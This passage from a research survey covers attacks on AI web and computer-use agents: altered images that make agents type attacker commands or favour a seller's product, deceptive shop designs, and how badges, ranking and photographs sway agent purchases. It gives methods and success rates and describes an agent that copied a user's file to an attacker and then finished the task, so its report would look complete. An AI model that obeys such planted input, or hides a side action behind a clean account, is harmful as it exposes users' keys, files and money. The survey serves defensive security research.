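The image's position can matter even more. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' *AgentHijack* (2026), models produced the attacker's command in 11 of 12 trials when the image appeared exactly where the researchers had trained it to work. When they moved it to eight nearby positions, it failed in all 96 trials. An advertisement like this might fail to redirect the agent if the kettle page loaded with one extra line of text above the ad.

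To make an image work on new screens, attackers usually average over many screens when they compute it. Images that Aichberger and colleagues computed for a single screenshot never worked on new screenshots. When they used 12 tasks and 12 screenshots, the images worked on most combinations of new tasks and new screenshots.

### Images that make an agent carry out a command

Wang and colleagues' attack, later renamed WebInject, assumes the most powerful attacker, one who controls the whole page and can alter any pixel. Somebody with that much control often has simpler ways to do harm, as Evtimov and colleagues argued about checkout pages. Wang and colleagues tried to make agents click a randomly chosen point. They tested five fairly small open models on 212 real pages and 500 generated ones. Pop-ups with written instructions got the agents to click the attacker's chosen point in at most 35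 percent of cases.

The near-perfect success rates may not carry over to other agents. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) rebuilt most of WebInject from its description and tested it on SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action from the screenshot and then uses the page's code to find the matching element. The attack succeeded at both stages in 17 to 75 percent of tasks, depending on the model.

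In Aichberger and colleagues' study, the attacker controlled one picture that filled about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a post at the top of a social media feed. The picture made the agent write one of two complete short programs, either one that fills up the computer's memory or one that opens a pornographic website. The agent used a Llama 3.2 model in a Windows test environment, where software executed whatever program the model wrote. An attempt counted as a success only if the output matched the attacker's program exactly.

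On new tasks and screenshots, the images worked every time when the model always chose its most probable token, and 75 to 90 percent of the time when it sampled more freely. In a more realistic test, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts, and the agent took up to ten steps to reach the site. Success on new screenshots fell to 38 to 67 percent. Aichberger and colleagues suggest an image could spread by itself, like a computer worm, if it made agents share the post, but neither of their test programs did this.

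Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only an advertisement slot or a seller's panel, about 300 pixels square, on an otherwise trustworthy site. The attacker uses an image generator to keep the picture looking natural, and aims for something a dishonest advertiser might want, such as a click on a button in the advertisement. Across 163 tasks on stored screenshots from 137 websites, the agent SeeAct took the action the attacker wanted in 70 to 97 percent of tasks, depending on which of four open models it ran on. A web-browsing plug-in for OpenClaw, another agent, did so in 98.5 percent. Written instructions in the same space succeeded in at most 27 percent of tasks on SeeAct and 44 percent on OpenClaw. Each image took about an hour to compute, which would hardly deter an advertiser.

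Dai and colleagues showed 30 participants pairs of screenshots and asked which one looked malicious. Participants picked the MIRAGE image in 22 of 300 comparisons. This is weak evidence that the image looks harmless, because the other screenshot in each pair also contained an attack, often a pop-up or a written command. Comparing the MIRAGE image with an untouched page would have been a harder test.

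Liu and colleagues tested whether such an image causes real damage. A user asks for something harmless, such as saving a short note, and the agent visits a technical web page that contains an altered picture. The picture is meant to make the agent open a terminal and type a command. The 15 commands included ones to copy the user's private key, delete a folder of course notes and stop a VPN service. They ran 120 cases on each of five open models and computed the images separately for each model. The table gives the percentage of cases that reached each stage.

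| Model | Produced the command | Software accepted it as an action | Damage done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All five | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

The first column comes from stored screenshots and the other two from live runs, so part of the drop is due to the difference between a saved image and a live page. Agents also wrote commands in a form their software couldn't use, clicked in the wrong place, or went back to the user's task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time but never did any damage, so a study that counted only model output would have ranked it the most vulnerable of the five.

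This looks like the "security by incompetence" that Evtimov and colleagues found with planted text, and more capable agents may lose that protection. But the two Qwen models don't fit the pattern, because the attack did less damage with the larger one. The test also favoured the attacker, because every user task already required a terminal, the picture measured 700 by 500 pixels, and the attacker could change its colours twice as much as in Wang and colleagues' main tests.

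In one successful run, the agent copied a file into the attacker's folder and then continued the installation the user had requested. A final report that described only the installation would have seemed complete.

### Images that only change which item the agent picks

Someone reading a log of the agent's actions could spot an unexpected terminal command, but would see nothing odd if an altered photograph made the agent buy one kettle instead of another, because the user did ask it to buy a kettle. A detector that searches the screenshot for written instructions would also miss the attack, because the attacker hasn't written any.

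An early benchmark of this kind, VisualWebArena-Adv, altered a product's picture so that a separate captioning model would describe it in words that suited the attacker. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, retested the method and counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. It succeeded 9 to 16 percent of the time. For agents without a captioning model, they altered the image to make the agent's rationale name the attacker's product as the best match. These agents clicked that product only about 15 percent of the time. We can't tell from the click rate alone whether the rationale seldom changed or the click didn't follow it.

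Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, targeted the model's attention rather than its output. As a model writes each token, it gives every part of its input a weight, called attention, which determines how much that part contributes to the token. Seip and Hein altered a product photograph to increase its share of the model's total attention to the screenshot. They assume the attacker is a seller on a trusted shopping site who can upload a photograph but can't choose where it appears or what appears next to it.

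With five products on the page, the agents picked the seller's product about 20 percent of the time when its photograph was unaltered, the rate expected by chance, and 83.7 percent of the time when it was altered. The unaltered photograph serves as the control, so the increase of about 64 percentage points reflects the alteration rather than the photograph's attractiveness.

Asking the agents to write out their reasoning did not protect them. Three of the four models picked the seller's product more often when they reasoned first than when they only clicked. This may be because Seip and Hein designed the attack mainly for agents that reason first. They computed the alteration using the response the model usually gives when it chooses that product, so the attack can work without anything strange appearing in the stated reasoning.

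Han and colleagues tested a similar attack, WebMirage, on a much larger scale. Many web agents choose an item by naming a label, such as "B" or "21", and the labels can change whenever the page reloads. Older attacks aimed at one fixed label and failed when it moved to another product. WebMirage recalculates the target product's label for each arrangement of the page and ignores the parts of the model's response that don't affect the click, including most of its explanation.

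The researchers tested the attack on 13 real websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services, and on a copy of a shop. They inserted the altered picture only in their own browser, so other visitors never received it. They kept only the 2,250 tasks in which the agent had chosen an item other than the attacker's on the unaltered page. With the altered picture, the agent switched to the attacker's item in 91.9 percent of these tasks, compared with 17.4 percent for the strongest older attack. Some switches may have happened by chance, but probably only a few, since a text-based attack on the same tasks produced a switch only 5 to 10 percent of the time.

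Moving the attacker's item and changing the items around it lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. SeeAct selected the attacker's item in 90 percent of tasks and completed a purchase, booking or hire in 86.9 percent. When the user wanted something unrelated, agents chose the attacker's item at most 3 percent of the time, so most other users would see nothing unusual.

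The attack was weakest on home-service sites, where it worked in 69 to 80 percent of tasks. Photographs there are smaller, and requests often depend on facts such as a babysitter's experience, which a photograph doesn't convey. Halving the permitted colour change, which makes the alteration harder to see, also reduced success on shopping tasks from 94 to 73 percent.

### Do these attacks threaten commercial agents?

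Text hidden in an image has already redirected agents. Chaikin and Sahib used it against Comet, and Trail of Bits used it against several Google products, both without access to any model's weights. Any model that reads text well can read a faint instruction.

The evidence for altered pixels comes mostly from open models, whose weights anyone can download. All six studies, from WebInject to WebMirage, used the weights of the models under attack to get their main results. Wang and colleagues did not test closed models, whose weights are private. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited against closed models because it needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Aichberger and colleagues computed a single image to attack three Llama models. It worked at least 90% of the time on each but failed on a fourth model from the same family.

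Han and colleagues found that images computed for one model worked 81 to 94 percent of the time on closely related models, such as a newer version, but only 4.5 to 24 percent of the time on models from other families. In those other families, the images still made the attacker's chosen command more probable in every case, but usually not enough to change the click.

Altered images do mislead leading closed models when the attacker has the easier task of making the model describe one picture as if it were another. The attacker uses open models to find changes that should also work on the closed one. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary web interfaces, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against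 Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7 percent across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, about 21 percentage points above the best earlier method.

Newer models are not clearly safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69 percent on Claude 4.6 and 77 percent on Claude 4.7.

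These rates depend heavily on how closely the description has to match the attacker's target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applied a very strict threshold, and its success rates on closed models ranged from 3 to 15 percent. An attack that has to produce an exact terminal command needs at least that much precision. It also has to work from one part of a busy screenshot, whereas in the description tests the model sees only the altered picture.

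A selection attack may need less. If a closed model can mistake a panda for a dog, a seller might be able to make a cheap kettle look to an agent like the steel one the user described. The product's name and price would still appear as text, which might be enough to correct the mistake. The description tests don't settle this because they involve no competing products or purchase.

However, Seip and Hein point out that several companies build their commercial agents by further training open models. They found that their altered photographs also worked on adapted versions whose weights they had not used. A company that keeps its adapted weights private can therefore still be exposed, because an attacker can compute the image on the public original.

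## How often do deceptive interface designs mislead agents?

Most deceptive designs are aimed at people and contain no instructions to an AI system. For example, a shop selling a kettle might tick "two-year warranty" in advance or hide the delivery charge until the last step. A filter that searches for planted instructions would miss these designs, because ticked boxes and delivery charges are ordinary parts of an online shop.

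Agents will also encounter deceptive designs far more often than planted instructions, which are rare on the web as a whole. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) cites a European Commission check of 399 online shops that found manipulative practices on 148.

### Six categories, 700 tasks

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) sorts deceptive designs into six categories, four of which are described here. Sneaking adds something extra to the purchase, such as a $6 descaling kit that the shop puts in the basket with a kettle. Urgency is time pressure, such as a countdown beside the kettle. Misdirection relies on layout or wording, such as a box labelled "Untick if you do not want to stop receiving offers". Social proof uses other shoppers' behaviour, such as a notice that 214 people bought the kettle today.

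Obstruction makes an option tedious to choose. The shop might show a cheaper kettle's price only after the visitor adds it to the basket, or let people join a delivery club with one click but make them phone to leave. Forced action adds an unrelated demand to a task. For example, the shop might seem to require an account, although a small link lets visitors check out as guests. Every design in DECEPTICON includes a way to avoid it, as that link does, so an agent can always finish the task without being misled.

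For 600 of the tasks, language models built small shopping, booking and information sites and added one deceptive design to each, working from pictures and descriptions of real examples. Cuvin and colleagues checked the candidates by hand and discarded almost 70 percent. The other 100 tasks use saved copies of real pages that already contained such designs, put there by the pages' owners. They scored separately whether the agent reached the user's goal and whether the design worked. Both can happen in one run, as when an agent buys the right kettle and an unwanted warranty.

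They also recruited 200 people to do the same tasks without telling them about the designs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the design worked. The category figures come from the generated tasks.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 81.3 | 70.8 | 71.9 | 62.5 | 86.2 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| Urgency | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 22.7 |
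| Misdirection | 65.6 | 54.2 | 56.3 | 50.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| Social proof | 90.0 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 60.0 | 17.7 |
| Obstruction | 100.0 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 85.7 | 44.0 |
| Forced action | 72.2 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 45.5 | 66.7 | 33.8 |
| All generated tasks | 78.5 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 59.6 | 31.0 |
| All real pages | 71.4 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 55.0 | 33.4 |

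Deceptive designs misled agents about as often on real pages as on generated ones, so the result doesn't depend on language models having written the designs. Sneaking is the only category where people did about as badly as some agents. The gap between people and agents is widest for social proof, which worked on fewer than one in five people but on most agents nearly every time.

### What the control pages establish

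Each generated task also has a control page, which is the same page without the deceptive design. Agents reached the user's goal in 98.7 to 100 percent of runs on the control pages, compared with 20 to 37 percent on the pages with the design. The tasks themselves were therefore easy, and the design caused nearly all the failures. The real pages have no controls, so the evidence that the designs caused failures there is weaker.

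No control run produced the outcome a deceptive design was meant to cause, so the percentages for generated tasks are steering effects under the subtraction described earlier. For some designs, though, this was inevitable, because an agent can't accept a pre-ticked warranty on a page that doesn't offer one. The fall in completed tasks is better evidence, but it doesn't isolate deception either, because the control pages also have fewer elements. Adding a control page that offers the warranty honestly, with an empty box, would show how much of the effect comes from the misleading default and how much from clutter. Blank pop-ups served this purpose in Zhang, Yu and Yang's study.

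### Designs inserted into live sites

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) got a much milder result in *SusBench*. They wrote 123 deceptive designs of nine types and used a browser extension to insert them into 55 live sites, including Amazon and Domino's, as the pages loaded. Five agents and 29 people worked on tasks from a set of 313. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 people said they had thought the designs were part of the sites.

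People avoided the deceptive designs 67.5 percent of the time and the agents did so 62.4 to 68.3 percent of the time, with no statistically detectable difference. The participants were mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online, so other people might do worse.

The type of design mattered far more than whether a person or an agent faced it. People and agents combined avoided a bright "yes" button beside a faint "no" 99 percent of the time, fake social proof 93 percent, guilt-inducing wording 90 percent and forced action 89 percent. They avoided trick wording only 45 percent of the time, preselected options 29 percent and hidden information 11 percent. To avoid hidden information, they had to click on a line of text that revealed an extra fee, and both agents and people usually didn't.

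The form of an agent's input may also affect how often it is misled. Two screenshot-only agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, avoided pop-up advertisements 65.5 percent of the time, while three agents that read the page's structure avoided them 93 to 100 percent of the time. Some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see but still appeared in the page's element list. The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding them 84 percent of the time, compared with 45 to 69 percent for the others. In some of these cases, the software had drawn a box around the button that left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. Each agent was tested on only about 30 tasks per type of advertisement, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

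People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, but GPT-5 fell for 71 percent in DECEPTICON and 32 percent in SusBench. The different mix of designs in each study probably explains much of that gap. Several SusBench types offer something the user never asked for, with a clearly visible way to decline, and agents decline. SusBench's three hardest types worked 55 to 89 percent of the time, which is in DECEPTICON's range.

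### Nothing false on the page

An agent can avoid every deceptive design and still buy the wrong product, so Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) score the final purchase in *CAVEAT*. They built replicas of nine kinds of marketplace, from groceries to short-term lodging, and wrote 52 requests, each with exactly one best product. A request might ask for the lightest laptop under $1,000.

Each request runs in two versions of the marketplace, a neutral one and one that uses eight common selling techniques to favour a random set of products that never includes the best one. The catalogue and prices are identical in both, every statement is true, and the agent can find every cost before paying. The second version fits the definition of deceptive design used here, though some readers may hesitate to call it that. The seller has arranged the site to lead buyers to products that serve them worse, and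 regulators restrict some of the techniques for that reason.

The measure is a simple difference:

$$\Delta = R(\mathcal{E}_0) - R(\mathcal{E})$$

Across five families of models, the share of runs that ended with the best product fell from 78.6 percent in the neutral marketplace to 17.3 percent in the one with the selling techniques, a drop of 61.3 percentage points. Purchases of the six favoured products rose from 1.3 to 62.8 percent of all runs, so the agents were mostly buying what the marketplace steered them towards, not just making more mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, set to a low level of reasoning, did best, but its share of runs ending with the best product still fell from 91.0 to 53.8 percent.

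Li and colleagues then switched on one technique at a time, using the same model on 20 general shopping tasks that it had solved every time in the neutral version. Sponsored placement lowered the success rate by 36.7 percentage points, and a biased ranking lowered it by 25. The drops were 16.7 points for drip pricing, which reveals part of the price late, 10 for preselected extras, and between 1.7 and 6.7 for each of the other four. All eight together lowered the rate by 48.3 points, far less than the sum of the separate drops, so the techniques seem to exploit the same weaknesses.

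One of those weaknesses is stopping too early. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, agents opened its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and purchases rose from 0 to 48. Being easier to find can't explain the purchases, since agents had looked at the product and rejected it in most runs before the move.

Drip pricing also misleads agents. For example, a kettle might be listed "from $24" when that price excludes the electric base and the product page gives the full price as $46. GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model in the same family, bought the product with the misleadingly low first price in 35 of 60 runs. According to Li and colleagues, agents often make a choice while a deciding fact is still missing or misread.

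These numbers aren't estimates of how often an agent would fail on a real marketplace, because the main test applies all eight techniques at once and always against the user. But sponsored placement is widespread, and it caused most of the failures by itself.

### Are more capable agents easier to mislead?

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that they are. They tested four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL and varied how much two other models could reason before acting. The last column below shows the remaining runs, which ended in neither outcome, calculated by subtracting the runs covered by the two outcomes from the total.

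| Model and setting | Goal reached (%) | Design worked (%) | Neither, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 11.7 | 43.8 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 11.5 | 58.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 23.2 | 72.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 38.6 | 73.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4 | 38.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,048 tokens | 38.5 | 57.7 | 3.8 |
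| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 26.9 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| o3, low effort | 41.8 | 67.2 | 0 |
| o3, medium effort | 38.5 | 68.0 | 0 |
| o3, high effort | 40.4 | 70.2 | 0 |

Much of the trend may only reflect weak models failing at the task. The smallest Qwen model reached neither outcome in at least 44 percent of its runs, and an agent that can't get to the checkout can't pay for a pre-ticked warranty. This is the same "security by incompetence" seen in the planted-text studies. Results for six other open models are similar. The designs worked on them in 23 to 65 percent of runs, but some of these models failed outright in up to 70 percent. If we exclude the failed runs and assume that none of them triggered the design, the range narrows to 67 to 78 percent.

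When Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2,048 to 16,384 reasoning tokens, the deceptive designs misled it more often and it reached the goal less often. Getting lost can't explain this change, because almost every run ended in one outcome or the other. Cuvin and colleagues suggest that the model overthinks what it has read. In one task, the user wanted "the best" air fryer, and a pop-up advertised one with a warning to secure it before it sold out. With few reasoning tokens, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different fryer. With many, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue to quality and bought the advertised fryer. This pattern comes from one model at two settings, and o3 barely changed.

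The 2026 results mostly show the opposite. In CAVEAT's general shopping tasks with all the techniques on, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its purchases of the best product from 51.7 to 90.0 percent of runs and cut its purchases of products the marketplace was promoting from 38.3 to 8.3 percent. Older models did much worse. GPT-4o and GPT-5 bought a promoted product about nine times in ten, so their poor results didn't come from getting lost before they could buy anything.

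Both findings could be true. Every fact in CAVEAT is accurate and the request has one right answer, so an agent that reasons longer can check more products and find it. An air fryer described only as "the best" gives the agent nothing to check, so an agent that reasons longer just thinks more about the seller's claims. More reasoning also did not help when the search was long. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort found the best one in 90 percent of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with the techniques on, where it always stopped on the first page.

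Shi and colleagues found no steady trend across models. They counted only runs in which the deceptive design had appeared, so that a model that got lost earlier wouldn't be counted as resisting it. They also gave the agents a one-sentence warning that sites might not be trustworthy. GPT-5.1 never clicked a standard pop-up, while GPT-4o did so in 53 percent of runs and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 62 percent. But all five models tested, including GPT-5.1, went ahead to checkout every time the cart contained an item they hadn't added or the total was 20 percent too high. A pop-up interrupts the task, so the agent has to deal with it, but an agent can complete a purchase with an inflated total and will notice the error only if it adds up the prices.

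### Why do studies disagree about social proof?

Social proof misled agents 60 to 94 percent of the time in DECEPTICON, but agents in SusBench avoided it more than 90 percent of the time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 designs on six agents and scored all six as avoiding social proof. In CAVEAT, popularity and scarcity notices alone made agents miss the best purchase in only one of 60 runs.

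The studies define success differently. In SusBench's example, a line about the offer's popularity appears above two buttons, one to start a free trial and one to decline. The user hasn't asked for a trial, so an agent that simply continues with its task declines and passes. Tang and colleagues required a decision based on the agent's "own judgment" rather than on what the majority had apparently done. They used one task per design, and their agents often took the first or cheapest item, which could count as avoidance even if the agent had paid no attention to the claim about the majority.

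DECEPTICON measures whether the agent ends up with the outcome the design promotes. For social proof, that seems to mean buying the item with the popularity message, since Cuvin and colleagues advised agents in a later test to choose any other item. This is a much harder test than turning down a free trial, because the agent has to buy something and the message favours one of the options. CAVEAT's agents also had to choose among products, but their instructions determined which one was best.

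Popularity claims probably sway agents when the user's request leaves the choice open. An agent looking for "the best kettle" has little to judge by besides the 214 buyers, while one looking for the cheapest 1.7-litre kettle can ignore them. This remains an inference, because none of the four studies kept the message fixed and varied the request. If it is correct, some of the failures in DECEPTICON are less clear-cut, because a vague request gives the agent some reason to choose what others bought.

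## Do position, badges and product photographs change what agents choose?

Every page of kettles in an online shop has to list one first. The shop or seller also picks the photographs, and many shops label a few products "best seller" or "sponsored". These choices could determine which kettle the user gets, even when they are neither an attack nor deceptive.

To measure the effect of a cue such as a badge, researchers show an agent the same products many times and randomly vary the order, labels, prices or pictures. Because the badges are assigned at random, an agent that picks badged products more often must be responding to the badge.

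### Eight products in random order

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES. The agent receives one screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and must choose a good one for someone with no particular requirements. The researchers copied Amazon listings for eight kinds of product and generated 500 pages for each kind. On every page they shuffled the positions, altered the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining".

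They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, the conditional logit, which gives each product *j* a score:

$$U_j = \beta_{\text{position}} + \beta_{\text{labels}} + \beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_j) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_j + \beta_{\text{reviews}}\ln(\text{reviews}_j) + \theta_j$$

$$P(\text{agent picks } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

Each *β* is the effect of one feature when the others stay the same, and *θ*ⱼ covers everything else that makes the product attractive, such as its brand. The table below shows how often each model would pick the product in each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the published position effects. Without any position effect, every figure would be 12.5 percent.

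| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11 | 37 | 13 |
| Top row, second | 27 | 12 | 8 |
| Top row, third | 23 | 12 | 20 |
| Top row, fourth | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Bottom row, first | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Bottom row, second | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Bottom row, third | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5 | 4 | 12 |

All three models favour the top row, but they differ in which columns they favour, so no single position is best for every agent. Preferences can also change between versions of a model. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, but the official release that replaced it favoured the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made no statistically significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and weakened the effect in Gemini without removing it.

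The "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini. The "Sponsored" label lowered the same 10 percent chance to between 8 and 9 percent, and the scarcity label had little effect or slightly reduced sales.

ACES measured the effect of the "Sponsored" label with the product's position held fixed, whereas sponsored placement in CAVEAT moved the product to a better position. This difference can explain why sponsored placement did more damage than any other selling technique in CAVEAT, despite the ACES result. Sellers who pay for a top slot probably gain much more from the position than they lose from the label.

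When Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, the order of the products still affected what the agents chose, so these effects don't come from how the models process images. The "Overall Pick" badge had an even larger effect, raising a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 56 and 73 percent. However, the models date from 2025, the researchers left out reasoning models, and the agents couldn't open product pages.

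### What the user asks for

The studies of social proof did not settle whether a cue matters less when the user's request is more specific. ACES tested this, but with the shop's endorsement instead of a popularity claim.

Two of its prompts differ only in the sentence "The user is price sensitive," which removed most of the "Overall Pick" badge's influence. The published estimates imply that, without this sentence, the badge raises a 10 percent chance of selection to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 17 percent for GPT-4.1 and 33 percent for Gemini. With it, the figures are 10, 11 and 13 percent, respectively.

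Prompting did less to reduce the effect of position. Both prompts also told the agent to ignore position, but being in the top row still nearly doubled a product's odds of selection with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, even for a price-sensitive user. Gemini switched to a slight preference for the bottom row.

### Two product pages, read as text

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with ABxLab, software that alters a web page before the agent receives it. On a copy of an online shop, the agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put the better product in the cart. It receives the code for the visible part of each page, but no screenshot.

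The researchers used 50 pairs of comparable products and ten short sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!" They added a sentence to one product, to the other, or to neither. They also recruited 30 people to choose between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. For the last column, they chose pairs with equal ratings and made the prices equal too.

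| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
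| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it had viewed first, which is why it seems immune to persuasion. For the other models in the table, the sentence had a much larger effect when ratings and prices were equal. With GPT-5, the effect rose from 13 to 53 points. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from models using a "best seller" sentence to choose between otherwise equal products.

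Order effects also grew when the products were otherwise equal, and most models then favoured the product they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 47 points, while GPT-5 showed no reliable preference.

Of the sentences tested, the claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller sentence. As in ACES, the user's instructions could override the cue. An expert's endorsement had almost no effect on agents told that the user distrusted expert recommendations, but agents told that the user valued such recommendations followed the endorsement almost every time.

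### What is a badge worth in dollars?

If two kettles are otherwise identical, almost any cue that favours one can lead an agent to choose it nearly every time. The choice rate can't go above 100 percent, so it can't distinguish a cue just strong enough to break a tie from one that would also outweigh a much higher price.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this ceiling by making the cue compete with money. They attach a cue to one of two matched products and raise that product's price until the agent picks it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the cue's price-equivalent:

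$$PE = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

Here *g* is the premium, as a percentage of the base price, and *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the agent picks the product with the cue. "Inf" means the smallest premium that meets the condition. The researchers tested premiums from 0 to 26 percent, with 24 trials for each pair of products at each premium. The product with the cue came first in half the trials, and each product in a pair carried the cue equally often.

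This audit used text product cards, not screenshots. The percentages below are for GPT-4o choosing between headphones, and the last column applies them to a $40 kettle.

| Sentence added to one product | Chosen at equal price (%) | Price-equivalent (%) | On a $40 kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95 | 1.6 | $0.64 |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99 | 2.0 | $0.80 |
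| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100 | 12.9 | $5.16 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100 | 19.8 | $7.92 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100 | 21.4 | $8.56 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72 | 22.3 | $8.92 |

With each of six cues in the audit, the agent chose the marked product at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel that preference ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. With two $40 kettles, the agent would stop favouring one marked "Only a few left in stock" once its price rose to about $40.64, but would keep favouring one marked "#1 best-selling" until its price reached about $48.56. In a test at equal prices, these two cues would have looked almost equally persuasive. A note about a serial number would also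 have looked highly persuasive, even though an 80-cent price increase would cancel its effect.

Choice rates can rank cues in the wrong order. When prices were equal, the agent chose the product with the sentence saying that nine out of ten buyers keep it less often than it chose the product described as scarce. But the "keep it" sentence made up for a price difference about 14 times as large as the scarcity cue did.

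The dollar figures are rough because the audit used only six pairs of headphones. The strong best-seller sentence was worth 10 percent for one pair and more than 26 percent for another, and rewording the question moved some results by several points. A second set of tests on coffee machines gave similar values for most cues.

A price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. In the Buecheler and colleagues audit, the expert recommendation was worth 19.8 percent to GPT-4o and 1.6 percent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Claude still chose the recommended product 75 percent of the time at equal price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept buying the best-seller at more than double the price, but it also picked the more expensive of two identical, unlabelled products almost half the time, so its choices aren't good evidence that the best-seller label influenced it.

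By the same method, appearing first affected GPT-4o's choices as much as a 1 percent difference in price, or 40 cents on the kettle. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the equivalent difference was 14 percent, or $5.60.

ACES gives much larger figures, and it did use screenshots. By its estimates, a product with the "Overall Pick" label could cost 92 percent more with Claude Sonnet 4, and 65 percent more with GPT-4.1, without losing sales. The products in ACES differed in brand and rating as well as price, while Buecheler and colleagues offered nearly identical products, where even a small price gap can decide the choice. The value of a badge therefore depends heavily on how similar the competing products are. The ACES estimates also extrapolate beyond most of the data, because its random price changes were mostly smaller than a third.

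Buecheler and colleagues showed a model the two cards as a screenshot to estimate how much a better photograph is worth. At equal prices, the model chose the first product every time, so they couldn't measure any effect of the photograph.

### Better photographs

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested photographs without prices. The researchers took 100 pictures each of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, and had an image generator make each picture more appealing while keeping the same object or person. They then edited the pictures in further rounds, using feedback from AI judges. The edits are plausible but easy to see, unlike the altered pixels in Seip and Hein's attack.

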